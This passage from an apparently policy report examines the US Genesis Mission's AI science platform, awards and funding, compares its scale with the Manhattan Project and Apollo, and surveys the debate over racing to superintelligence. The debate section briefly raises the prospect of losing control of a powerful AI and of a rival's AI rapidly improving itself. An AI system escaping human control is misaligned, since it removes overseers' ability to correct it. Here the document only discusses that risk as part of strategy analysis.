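Kratsios then had a month to work with other agencies on a longer list. The public version, released on 22 July, brought the number of challenges to 33, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The list went well beyond energy. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes plans by the Department of Veterans Affairs to train models on health records and genetic data to detect disease earlier, and by NASA to search more than 150 petabytes of telescope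 and spacecraft data. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear arsenal as part of the Energy Department, want AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon parts, including nuclear ones.

The February and March deadlines were for internal inventories and plans. Gil said in February that his teams were on track. He told FedScoop (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026) that they were already using AI to attack the platform and test its defences, though the data security plan was not due until late March.

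The review of robotic laboratories was due on 22 July. In late October the Department of Energy's online library of Genesis documents did not include one, though again the order did not require Wright to publish it. Other agencies had meanwhile begun to pay for such laboratories. Smith (2026) reported in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had committed $380 million to set up 20 of them with the Astera Institute.

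The department demonstrated the platform in a video at a summit in Washington on 22 July, a month before the August deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the audience applauded it, but that some people were slightly disappointed to see a recording. The order called for an "initial operating capability" on at least one challenge. FedScoop's account mostly describes how researchers would get access to models and tools, and it gives no result on a particular challenge. The video probably still met the requirement, because the order was worded loosely.

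The first annual report was due on 24 November 2026. It goes to the President, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether Wright delivered it on time.

### The platform in late 2026

*The Genesis Mission Platform*, from the Department of Energy, calls the American Science and Security Platform "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". The version in the July video was more like a shared portal to the department's computers, data and AI tools.

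A researcher signs in with an account from their university, company or laboratory. They choose an AI model in the Model Access Gateway and receive a key, a code that lets their software use the model. The narrator of the video promised "no waiting on procurement." The researcher can then connect the model to agents that run simulations, to the laboratories' datasets, and to tools that the department has built with the model context protocol, a common standard that lets an AI model operate other software. Researchers can also add their own tools.

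Single sign-on is a bigger achievement than it may sound, because CSIS had expected the laboratories' separate networks to be an obstacle. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told FedScoop that her team had spent several months working on both the administrative and technical problems. The sign-on system is built on the American Science Cloud, which links the laboratories' supercomputers, experimental facilities and data.

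The most capable models on the platform come from private companies. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the platform's agents run on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". The department also offers versions of such models that it has tuned for its own work, and other models for particular scientific fields. It did not name the companies' models when it announced the awards in July. Google's are probably among them, since Google promised the mission $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for their models. This fits Wright's description of Genesis as a way to "pivot" commercial AI towards science. The platform can improve whenever a company releases a better model, but the department depends on those companies for the reasoning models its agents use.

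In August the department started a project to reduce that dependence. It is developing a model called Genesis-Science-1 with the AI company Arcee. The model is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run it, so a laboratory could use it on its own machines without sending data to a supplier. Argonne National Laboratory is recruiting scientists to try it early, particularly those whose work standard AI tests cover poorly.

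The first round of awards opened the platform to 342 institutions. Some laboratory scientists had already been using it, including those at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in Berkeley, according to *American Science and Security Cloud*. For the platform as a whole, the self-improving loop of prediction and experiment was still mostly a plan. At the summit Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, said "we'll have" all the resources in one place to run such loops. In November Gil said it would still take "a huge amount of effort" to get the department's old datasets into a form AI can use (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

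### The awards

In March 2026, the Department of Energy invited research teams to apply for $293 million in funding (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). Officials called the response the largest to any funding call in the department's history. Gil said it was about two and a half times the next largest (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). UT Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding* reports more than 5,000 applications.

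On 22 July the department selected 278 projects, at most about one in 18 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department noted that selection did not commit it to pay, because it still had to negotiate each award.

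Most of these are "Phase I" projects, which are small. FedScoop reported that the department had allocated $250 million in July, of which $60 million was for one three-year nuclear energy project. If the other 277 projects shared the rest, they averaged about $690,000 each. The nuclear project is probably Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads and which Penn State (2026) describes as the first "Phase II" award. According to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*, Phase II projects are larger and normally run for three years on $6 million to $15 million, and each team must include a national laboratory and a company.

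On 8 October the department added 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million, and six in Phase I. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the total as 297, although the earlier 278 and these 18 make 296. The July and October awards come to about $409 million, more than the $293 million in the original call, possibly because the later figures include money for 2027 and 2028, which Congress would still have to provide.

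Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. The Phase I teams can compete for larger awards, for which the call for applications sets a deadline of 17 December 2026.

### What AI does in the projects

The most striking measurement so far comes from SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California. Its X-ray laser, the Linac Coherent Light Source, accelerates electrons to produce very short X-ray pulses, which scientists use to study molecules and materials. Different experiments need different beams, so the operators have to keep finding new settings. SLAC's researchers predict what the beam will do with a digital twin, a computer model of the laser. They have connected the model to AI agents, supercomputers and the laser itself so that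 it can keep learning while the laser runs.

In a Department of Energy newsletter published around the start of September, Gil wrote that the digital twin now makes predictions more than a million times faster than before, and that SLAC can tailor a beam much faster too. He gave a figure only for the predictions. The time it takes to tailor a beam matters more to a scientist waiting to use the laser, and faster predictions reduce it only to the extent that slow predictions were delaying the operators.

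Gil also reported an early discovery at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, where scientists want a cleaner way to extract rare-earth metals. Getting them out of ore or waste takes more than 500 chemical steps, with toxic reagents and high temperatures. The scientists are using AI to engineer biological molecules and cells that pick out the metal they want, and they are testing them in automated laboratories. With AI's help, they have found two molecules that capture terbium, a rare-earth metal.

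Gil said the method could "potentially" reduce the process to fewer than five steps, with equal or higher purity. The project is close to the loop envisaged in Trump's order, and it addresses one of the country's weaknesses. But Gil gave no figures for how much terbium the molecules capture or what the process would cost, and it would take much more work to get from a molecule that works in a laboratory to an operating refinery.

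Both results came from continuing work at the national laboratories, which Gil distinguished from the 278 new projects. The new teams had been at work for a few months at most, so their projects can only be judged by their plans. Two of the October awards give an idea of the range:

- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company building a fusion demonstration device called SPARC, will make a digital twin of it to simulate and improve its operation.
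- The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. RNA is a molecule that cells use to carry and control genetic information, and the larger database will be used to train models that could help scientists engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.

The San Diego team will spend much of its effort producing data for AI to learn from. In both cases the department has described what the team will build but hasn't set a public target, such as a date or a cost saving, that outsiders could use to judge the result.

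Some of the laboratories' other uses of AI are more mundane. Savannah River National Laboratory turns nuclear waste into glass for long-term storage. Its director, Johney Green, hopes AI models will help its scientists understand the gases this process gives off, which could let the equipment run longer between stoppages. That would save money, and it may be easier to achieve than a scientific breakthrough.

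### How much money there is

Officials have attached several large sums to Genesis. They overlap and should not be added together.

| Source | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, December 2025 | Over $320 million | First investments in the platform, from the 2025 tax law and other appropriations |
| Energy Department, July and October 2026 | About $409 million | Research awards, some of them lasting several years |
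| Federal agencies, July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Commitments, including 2027 money that Congress had not yet voted |
| Companies and other partners, November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models, tokens and other support |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Budget for the department's AI and quantum office, which both chambers refused |
| Senate draft for 2027 | About $467.8 million | The most that three Energy Department offices could spend on Genesis work |

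The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced the first of these sums just over two weeks after Trump signed the order. Two months later, Gil would not say how much the whole mission was likely to cost.

The $5 billion is the hardest figure to interpret because the White House did not break it down or say how much was new. More than 15 agencies were to contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, some of which, such as NASA's archive, already existed. Figures from individual agencies add up to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the total. Smith lists over $200 million from the Pentagon in 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027, and about $560 million from the NSF, including the robotic laboratories. NASA expects to contribute over $100 million over several years, according to the American Institute of Physics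 newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The rest is the Energy Department's $250 million.

More than half of this $2.4 billion is the Pentagon's 2027 money, which Congress had not yet approved. On the day of the announcement, Kratsios told a House committee that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the total falls, the government can give more to Genesis only by spending less on other research or by putting the Genesis name on work it would have funded anyway. Both may be worthwhile, but neither would add $5 billion to total research spending.

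The NSF had about $8.8 billion in 2026, and the President asked Congress to cut that to $4.0 billion in 2027. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told Tech Policy Press that the Energy Department's $293 million was "a good thing to do" but that he worried about the proposed NSF cut, which was about 16 times as large.

The companies' contributions grew quickly. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which brings outside organisations together with the laboratories. By November the total had reached $2.5 billion, and membership had grown from about 40 organisations to about 70. The July total included some direct funding, computing credits, access to models, and experts' time. Credits help researchers who would otherwise have to buy computing, but a laboratory can't use them to pay a student or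 repair a magnet. They probably cost a company less to provide than their list price, and they may win it future customers.

In June the department also launched a $1 billion research partnership with two Japanese ministries, starting with laboratory systems that use AI and robots, according to Potomac Officers Club.

### What Congress was willing to pay

The administration wanted Congress to fund Genesis through a new office. It created the Office of AI and Quantum in late 2025, separate from the Office of Science, and requested a 2027 budget of $1.2 billion for it. It also requested a 15% cut to the Office of Science.

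Both chambers refused the $1.2 billion without rejecting Genesis itself. AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026) reported that the House bill would raise the Office of Science's budget by 1%, to $8.5 billion, and increase AI and quantum research there in support of the mission. House appropriators also asked the department for a briefing on how much support Genesis would need in future, AIP noted. They seem to have favoured the research but not the plan to pay for it at the expense of existing science programmes.

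The Senate appropriations committee's draft, released in November, would allow three of the department's offices to spend up to about $467.8 million of their budgets on Genesis, or 39% of what the White House had requested for one office. Genesis could receive less than that amount.

Congress had not passed a final bill when Wilkinson interviewed Gil in late November. The department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on 11 December 2026, and lawmakers were due back with less than two weeks to reach a compromise. Another stopgap would probably keep Genesis at roughly its 2026 level.

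Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not yet have the impact it should. He called Genesis "a decade-long endeavor" that could not succeed on the scale he wanted "without Congress making it their own". In June he had told Axios that he needed more money for research and a bipartisan law to put the mission on a permanent footing. Such a law would matter because a decade from the order runs to November 2035, almost seven years after Trump leaves office, and a later president could revoke the order alone.

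### The dispute over diverted research money

Scientists began to worry about their budgets within weeks of the launch. Adrian Cho, a science journalist, reported fears that the department would carve its new offices out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer of the department told him.

More specific reports followed in the spring of 2026, and Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants, covered them in several articles. In one, Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their 2026 programme budgets would fall by about a third. Congress had rejected a proposed cut to the Office of Science and kept its funding fairly steady, so Almeida attributed the loss to money the department had moved to Genesis. Griffin (2026), in *DOE’s AI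 Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, put the amount moved at nearly 10% of the office's $8.4 billion budget.

These accounts are secondhand, and their figures are hard to reconcile. Ten percent of the budget would be about $840 million, while Almeida put Genesis's needs at $320 million, or about 4%. The department had also taken part of its first $320 million from the tax law rather than the Office of Science's regular budget. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* points out another cause, the rising cost of running large facilities, which takes up more than half of the $866 million nuclear physics budget. With a flat budget, that increase alone would leave less for grants.

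In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed the reports that his office was diverting research funds. Some evidence supports him. Six of the department's offices issued the call for applications, so the Office of Science did not have to cover the whole cost. Some of the money also went back to physicists through the October awards. A team led by MIT will use AI to speed up calculations about fundamental particles, and one led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will use it to run and design accelerators.

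But this does not help a nuclear physicist whose experiment has little use for AI. Congress gave the Office of Science about the same amount as before, so any money its programmes put into Genesis was no longer available for their other grants. CSIS had predicted this when Trump signed the order without new money. It is unclear how much money the department moved, but it could hardly have started a programme of this size in 2026 without taking some from the research it already funded.

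## How the three efforts compare with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

In their peak years, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), according to a 2009 analysis by Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service. Share of GDP is the fairest measure for comparing the AI efforts with them because it needs no correction for 80 years of inflation.

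### What the originals cost

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Duration | 5 fiscal years, 1942–46 | 14 fiscal years, 1960–73 |
| Peak year, share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak year, share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Workforce at the peak | About 125,000 | About 400,000 |

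Stine's shares hold up, but the peak year Stine gives for the Manhattan Project, 1946, looks wrong. If the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP in the same year, federal spending must have been 40% of GDP. That was roughly true in the last full year of the war, but by fiscal 1946 the share had fallen to about a quarter. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) also shows that the project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, which leaves only about $300 million for the following year. The peak probably came in fiscal 1945.

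investingLive (2026) gives Apollo's peak as 4.4% of federal spending, twice Stine's figure, but that is the share for all of NASA, which was also launching satellites and probes. Stine counted only Apollo's $3.0 billion in 1966.

Estimates in today's money vary more. TechRadar, citing Reuters, puts the Manhattan Project at about $36 billion and Apollo at $250–300 billion. Stine's $98 billion for Apollo would be only about $145 billion today, adjusted for general inflation. Part of the gap depends on what counts as Apollo, since NASA has also published a total of $25.4 billion in the money of the time, which may include later uses of Apollo's spacecraft. Using that total would raise the $145 billion to about $190 billion, so the rest of the gap must come from the choice of price index.

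About 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project in June 1944, close to one American in a thousand. But workers came and went, and Atomic Heritage Foundation's *More About Our Profiles* cites an estimate by the historian Alex Wellerstein that half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on it at some point. The same shares of today's US population would equal well over 300,000 people at once and about 1.4 million in all. NASA usually puts Apollo's workforce at 400,000 people, most of them employed by contractors. Trump promised that Stargate would create 100,000 jobs.

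### The same sum for the AI efforts

American GDP was $30.8 trillion in 2025 and was running at $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation, which brings it to about $33 trillion a year.

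| Spending | Working | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate's pledge, average year | $500 billion ÷ 4 = $125 billion; ÷ $30.8 trillion | 0.41% |
| Genesis, Senate draft's ceiling for 2027 | $0.468 billion ÷ $33 trillion | 0.0014% |
| Genesis, White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion ÷ $33 trillion | 0.0036% |
| Genesis, commitments by all agencies | $5 billion ÷ $33 trillion | 0.015% |
| All AI investment in the US, 2026 | $581 billion ÷ $33 trillion | 1.8% |

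Stargate's pledged spending matches or exceeds that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo as a share of GDP. The pledge averages 0.41% of GDP over four years, while the other two reached 0.4% only at their peaks. The Manhattan Project averaged $440 million a year and Apollo $1.4 billion, each about half its peak. By late 2026, however, Stargate's partners had spent far less than the pledged $125 billion a year.

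Genesis is far smaller than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Their peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would be $132 billion a year today, about 280 times the most that the Senate's draft would allow the Energy Department for Genesis in 2027. The gap is narrower as a share of federal spending, because the wartime government took up much more of the economy. But the Manhattan Project's 1% of federal spending would still be more than $70 billion today, about 150 times the Senate's ceiling. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, which they do not plan to do, it would be about a twenty-sixth of the $132 billion.

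Wright's "second Manhattan Project" has no budget to put in the table, because other people were to supply the money.

### Private spending in 2026

Companies have supplied much of the money. In late October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their forecasts, which ranged from about $140 billion at Meta to $220 billion at Amazon. In the third quarter the four spent over $210 billion, 84% of what they had spent in all of 2024. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level.

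The $730 billion is 2.2% of US GDP, but it includes what the four companies build abroad and some investment unrelated to AI. It also leaves out all other companies. Goldman Sachs economists try to correct for this in *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). They count whatever the largest technology companies spend above their 2022 level as AI investment, add other companies, and use the locations of announced projects to estimate the US share. Their estimate is $581 billion for the US and $1 trillion for the world.

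Goldman Sachs acknowledges that some of those assumptions are hard to verify, but it reached similar totals with two other methods. Epoch AI instead calculates the American share from national statistics on computers and data centre construction, plus its own estimate for networking equipment. It counts only computer purchases above the 2015 to 2022 trend, though these may still include some ordinary office equipment.

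Private companies were therefore spending about four and a half times as large a share of GDP on AI in 2026 as the government spent on either the Manhattan Project or Apollo in that programme's peak year. Earlier investment booms are closer precedents than either government programme because in those booms, as in AI, many rivals built much the same thing at once and hoped to find customers for it. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, compares AI spending with the telecoms boom, which peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and the housing boom, which reached 6.6% in 2005.

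### What a national project could have trained

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) converted the historical spending into computing power. They imagined a project in which the US government pooled the companies' chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. For the Manhattan Project, that share was 0.4%, or $122 billion a year at mid-2025 GDP. For Apollo they used 0.8%, or $244 billion, because they counted all of NASA's spending.

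They then worked out the largest training run that the higher sum could pay for:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware.
2. At first, each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, which is what Nvidia's H100 chip offered. This improves by 30% a year.
3. All the chips train one model for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed. Using less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

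The result is about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project could pool most of the country's chips, equivalent to 27 million H100s. This gave 3 × 10^29. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

A run of that size at one site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could get this power by directing gas plants already planned for 2027 to supply the project. They were less sure about chips, because a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply just when the government most wanted them. They were also less sure about timing, because engineers have to run smaller experiments before a much larger training run, and more money does little to shorten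 that work.

Berg and Ho's estimate assumed ample investment, and by 2026 companies were investing more than twice $244 billion a year in American AI without a national project. Chips were plentiful too, but they belonged to competing companies and were spread across many sites. Even the finished Abilene campus has the equivalent of only about a million H100s, against the 27 million that Berg and Ho imagined, and OpenAI's much larger campus in Ohio is years from completion. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing and bring progress forward by about a year. No company can make its competitors pool their chips, and the administration has not tried to.

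### Who is in charge, and of what

The table compares how the five efforts were organised. Nobody at the Stargate announcement claimed to be starting a Manhattan Project, so the speakers are not at fault if Stargate differs from it.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Stargate | Wright's "second Manhattan Project" | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Federal government | Federal government | Investors, lenders and suppliers | Companies and electricity customers | Federal government, with credits and other support from companies |
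| Who commands | General Groves | NASA | OpenAI, through deals with many owners | Nobody | Gil, under Wright; Kratsios coordinates other agencies |
| Product | An atomic bomb | A Moon landing and safe return | Data centres for OpenAI | More electricity and a lead in AI | A research platform and faster science |
| Deadline | Before Germany | The end of the 1960s | January 2029, for the money | None | 270 days for a first version; ten years to double productivity |
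| Secrecy | Extreme, even towards Congress | Little | Commercial | Little | Mostly open, with classified work |
| Rival | Germany | Soviet Union | China, mentioned mildly | China | China |

Son's target for Stargate, to spend $500 billion by a set date, is easy to check but is an unusual goal. Groves had to deliver a bomb and spent whatever that took. Stargate could reach its target just because everything cost more than planned.

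Wright's version has little in common with the Manhattan Project except a feared rival and a need for electricity. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* says such calls aim to mobilise public and private talent around AI infrastructure, as the original project unified the atomic effort, but Wright did nothing that unified the AI companies. The Manhattan Project's AAA priority rating let it get materials ahead of other buyers. The U.S.-China Commission had asked for a modern counterpart to that rating in 2024, but Wright's remedy was to remove obstacles for everyone.

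Of the three efforts, Genesis is the closest in form to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. It has a government sponsor, a named leader and the laboratories that the Manhattan Project left behind, but dozens of products instead of one. The South China Morning Post published an argument that structural differences of this kind, not the technology, make the comparison misleading.

### What historians object to

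Long before Trump's order, Wellerstein (2013), who studies nuclear secrecy, complained in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* that almost every week somebody called for a new one, whether for cancer, solar power or nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread after the Soviet Union collapsed. People generally use it to mean a big government investment in science, which leaves out much of what made the original unusual.

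The Manhattan Project was more an industrial effort than a scientific one. About 80% of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only 4% went to Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of spending was on facilities rather than day-to-day operations. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

This helps Wright's case a little, since he talked mostly about power plants and construction. It also makes Stargate, with its enormous halls and chips, look more like the Manhattan Project than its founders claimed. But people often exaggerate how much electricity the Manhattan Project used. Wellerstein rejects the claim that Oak Ridge used a seventh of the country's power, citing records that put the share nearer 0.9%. American data centres already use several times that share.

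Genesis, with its scientists, datasets and robotic laboratories, is more like Los Alamos, so it could arguably be measured against that 4% of the project rather than the whole. Los Alamos spent $74 million by the end of 1945, or about $25 million a year for three years, when GDP averaged a little under $220 billion. The same share of GDP today would be close to $4 billion a year. That is about eight times the Senate's ceiling for the Energy Department, but in the same range as the $5 billion from all the agencies, if that money were new and they spent it within a year or so.

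Wellerstein's second objection is about the Manhattan Project's secrecy, which shaped the rest of the project. Security staff would have visited anyone who publicly called for an atomic bomb during the war, though Soviet spies still infiltrated the project. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science administrator, warned that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the secrecy, so the early money came from funds the President could spend at his discretion. Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. It cost five times that, and Stine cites a still earlier estimate of $148 million, which makes the overrun nearly fifteenfold. Few members of Congress knew enough to complain.

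Gil has none of this freedom. He has to ask Congress for money in public, and both chambers have already refused his largest request. CAFE, a legal news site, asked whether a president can create something on the scale of the Manhattan Project through an executive order that relies on existing budgets and is "subject to available appropriations". Roosevelt's example suggests that a president can start one. But congressional leaders later gave Roosevelt's project open-ended funding, and without something similar Genesis will stay at the size its agencies can afford. Part of Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project more literally, because its first public challenges include weapons work, which Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* highlighted.

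The Manhattan Project began as insurance against a German bomb. German scientists looked into one but never built a programme capable of making it, and according to an essay in Common Dreams, the German threat had largely faded by the time the American project got going. The Americans did not know this at first, so their fear was reasonable. But the project continued after Germany dropped out, and its target became Japan. Wellerstein attributes this partly to secrecy, which left fewer than a dozen people in a position to question the policy.

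Wellerstein thought that only a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb could justify repeating the Manhattan Project. He suggested the Human Genome Project as a possible model for collaborations between government laboratories, universities and companies. It had few immediate results but gave biologists new tools and methods. Genesis has a similar aim, though this comparison is less stirring than the one in the executive order.

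### Whether the spending gap matters

Trump's order compared Genesis with the Manhattan Project only in "urgency and ambition", so its defenders can fairly say that nobody promised to spend as much. A cheap programme can still be urgent, and if most of the computers, models and laboratories already exist, connecting them may cost very little compared with building Oak Ridge from nothing. Doubling the productivity of American science is also as ambitious as anything Groves attempted, and arguably more so.

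However, urgency is harder to show without money. The Manhattan Project paid for several solutions at once. The Army spent $512 million on one uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, $478 million on a second that used a different method, and $16 million on a third. It also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case the Hanford reactors needed heavy water, which they did not. Genesis mostly gives teams small awards and lets them compete for larger ones later. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it takes longer, whereas Groves spent more to save time.

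The better defence is that private companies now do what the state did then. The figures for 2026 support this on scale, and the companies duplicate work much as the Army did, since each builds its own data centres and models. The spending also began well before the administration's speeches. According to Slok, investment by the largest technology companies rose from 0.3% of GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025. A government that tried to match it would probably just bid up the price of the same chips and turbines.

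But investors can change their minds, as they did when the telecoms boom collapsed after 2000 and helped to cause a recession. Groves did not need the bomb to make a profit. Private companies also choose their own goals, and they will build what they expect customers to pay for, which might not include a fusion reactor or a magnet without rare-earth metals. The government owned everything the Manhattan Project made, but its laboratories now use the companies' best AI models through access keys and donated credits, on terms that the companies have to agree to.

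## The dispute over a wartime-style race to AGI

Using the Manhattan Project as a model for AI means adopting its reason for urgency, the fear that an enemy would get there first. Since 2024, strategists have argued over whether that reason applies to AGI. Some of the sharpest critics of a race accept nearly everything its supporters believe about superintelligence, and argue that these beliefs are why racing is so dangerous.

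### The case for racing

Supporters of a race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Superintelligence might provide such a lead by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing an impenetrable missile defence. Either could leave the enemy unable to retaliate, and therefore unable to deter an attack.

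At least one senior administration official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, has made this argument. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, paraphrased Bessent as saying that a superintelligent China could wipe out America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient.

The supporters also argue that China is trying to build superintelligence, as the U.S.-China Commission implied in 2024, and that the United States could not make up for a late start. The Soviet Union caught up with the American bomb within four years, but superintelligence, they argue, would speed up all later military research, so the first country to have it might pull further ahead every month. A government that waited for proof of China's intentions might therefore act too late.

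Aschenbrenner also thought that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a "healthy lead" could use some of it for safety work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that cooperate.

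These arguments depend on AGI giving the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the leap in military power would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI spreads through economies as electricity did, coming first matters much less. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find the claim about deterrence very hard to accept. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. They reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

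### Sabotage by rivals

On 21 January 2025, the day of the Stargate announcement, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later he co-wrote the best-known argument against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine the project that the Commission seemed to want as a compound in the American desert, filled with chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. They argue that satellites would spot it at once. China would then expect either to be at America's mercy or to suffer the consequences if the Americans lost control of their AI, and they predict it would not wait for either to happen.

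China would have several ways to interfere, and the paper arranges them as a ladder:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training run, so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling systems or the power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data centres.
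5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, even if governments haven't noticed. Burying the data centres would not solve the problem. Construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. General Groves never faced the threat of enemy attack on his plants because Germany didn't know where they were.

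Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's computers over activity that looks harmless. The researchers think the danger would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

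A historical example in *Superintelligence Strategy* also counts against the paper's argument. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If Washington held back from attacking a country that had no nuclear weapons yet, Beijing might well hold back from attacking one with thousands.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) regard the threat of sabotage as useful but expect it to delay progress rather than stop it. They also warn that if companies get good at keeping hackers out, missiles would be the only credible threat left, which would make the standoff much more dangerous. The remedies in *Superintelligence Strategy* include agreeing in advance what each kind of attack means, building data centres far from cities, and letting AI systems carry out inspections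 without revealing secrets, none of which is compatible with a secret crash programme.

### The race as a trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the racers their assumptions, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are rational and know it. They then ask how the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find only three ways:

- China has not realised what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to.
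- The project stays secret, which is very unlikely given the buildings and electricity it needs.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. The race is then so close that neither side can afford to slow down for safety.

A lead big enough to allow time for safety work is also big enough to frighten the country behind, which is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead". Chinese spies could also get into an American project, as Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. American money would then pay for China's progress, but keeping the spies out would give China more reason to attack. A related objection, published in Lawfare, is that rivals copy AI advances so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up their progress.

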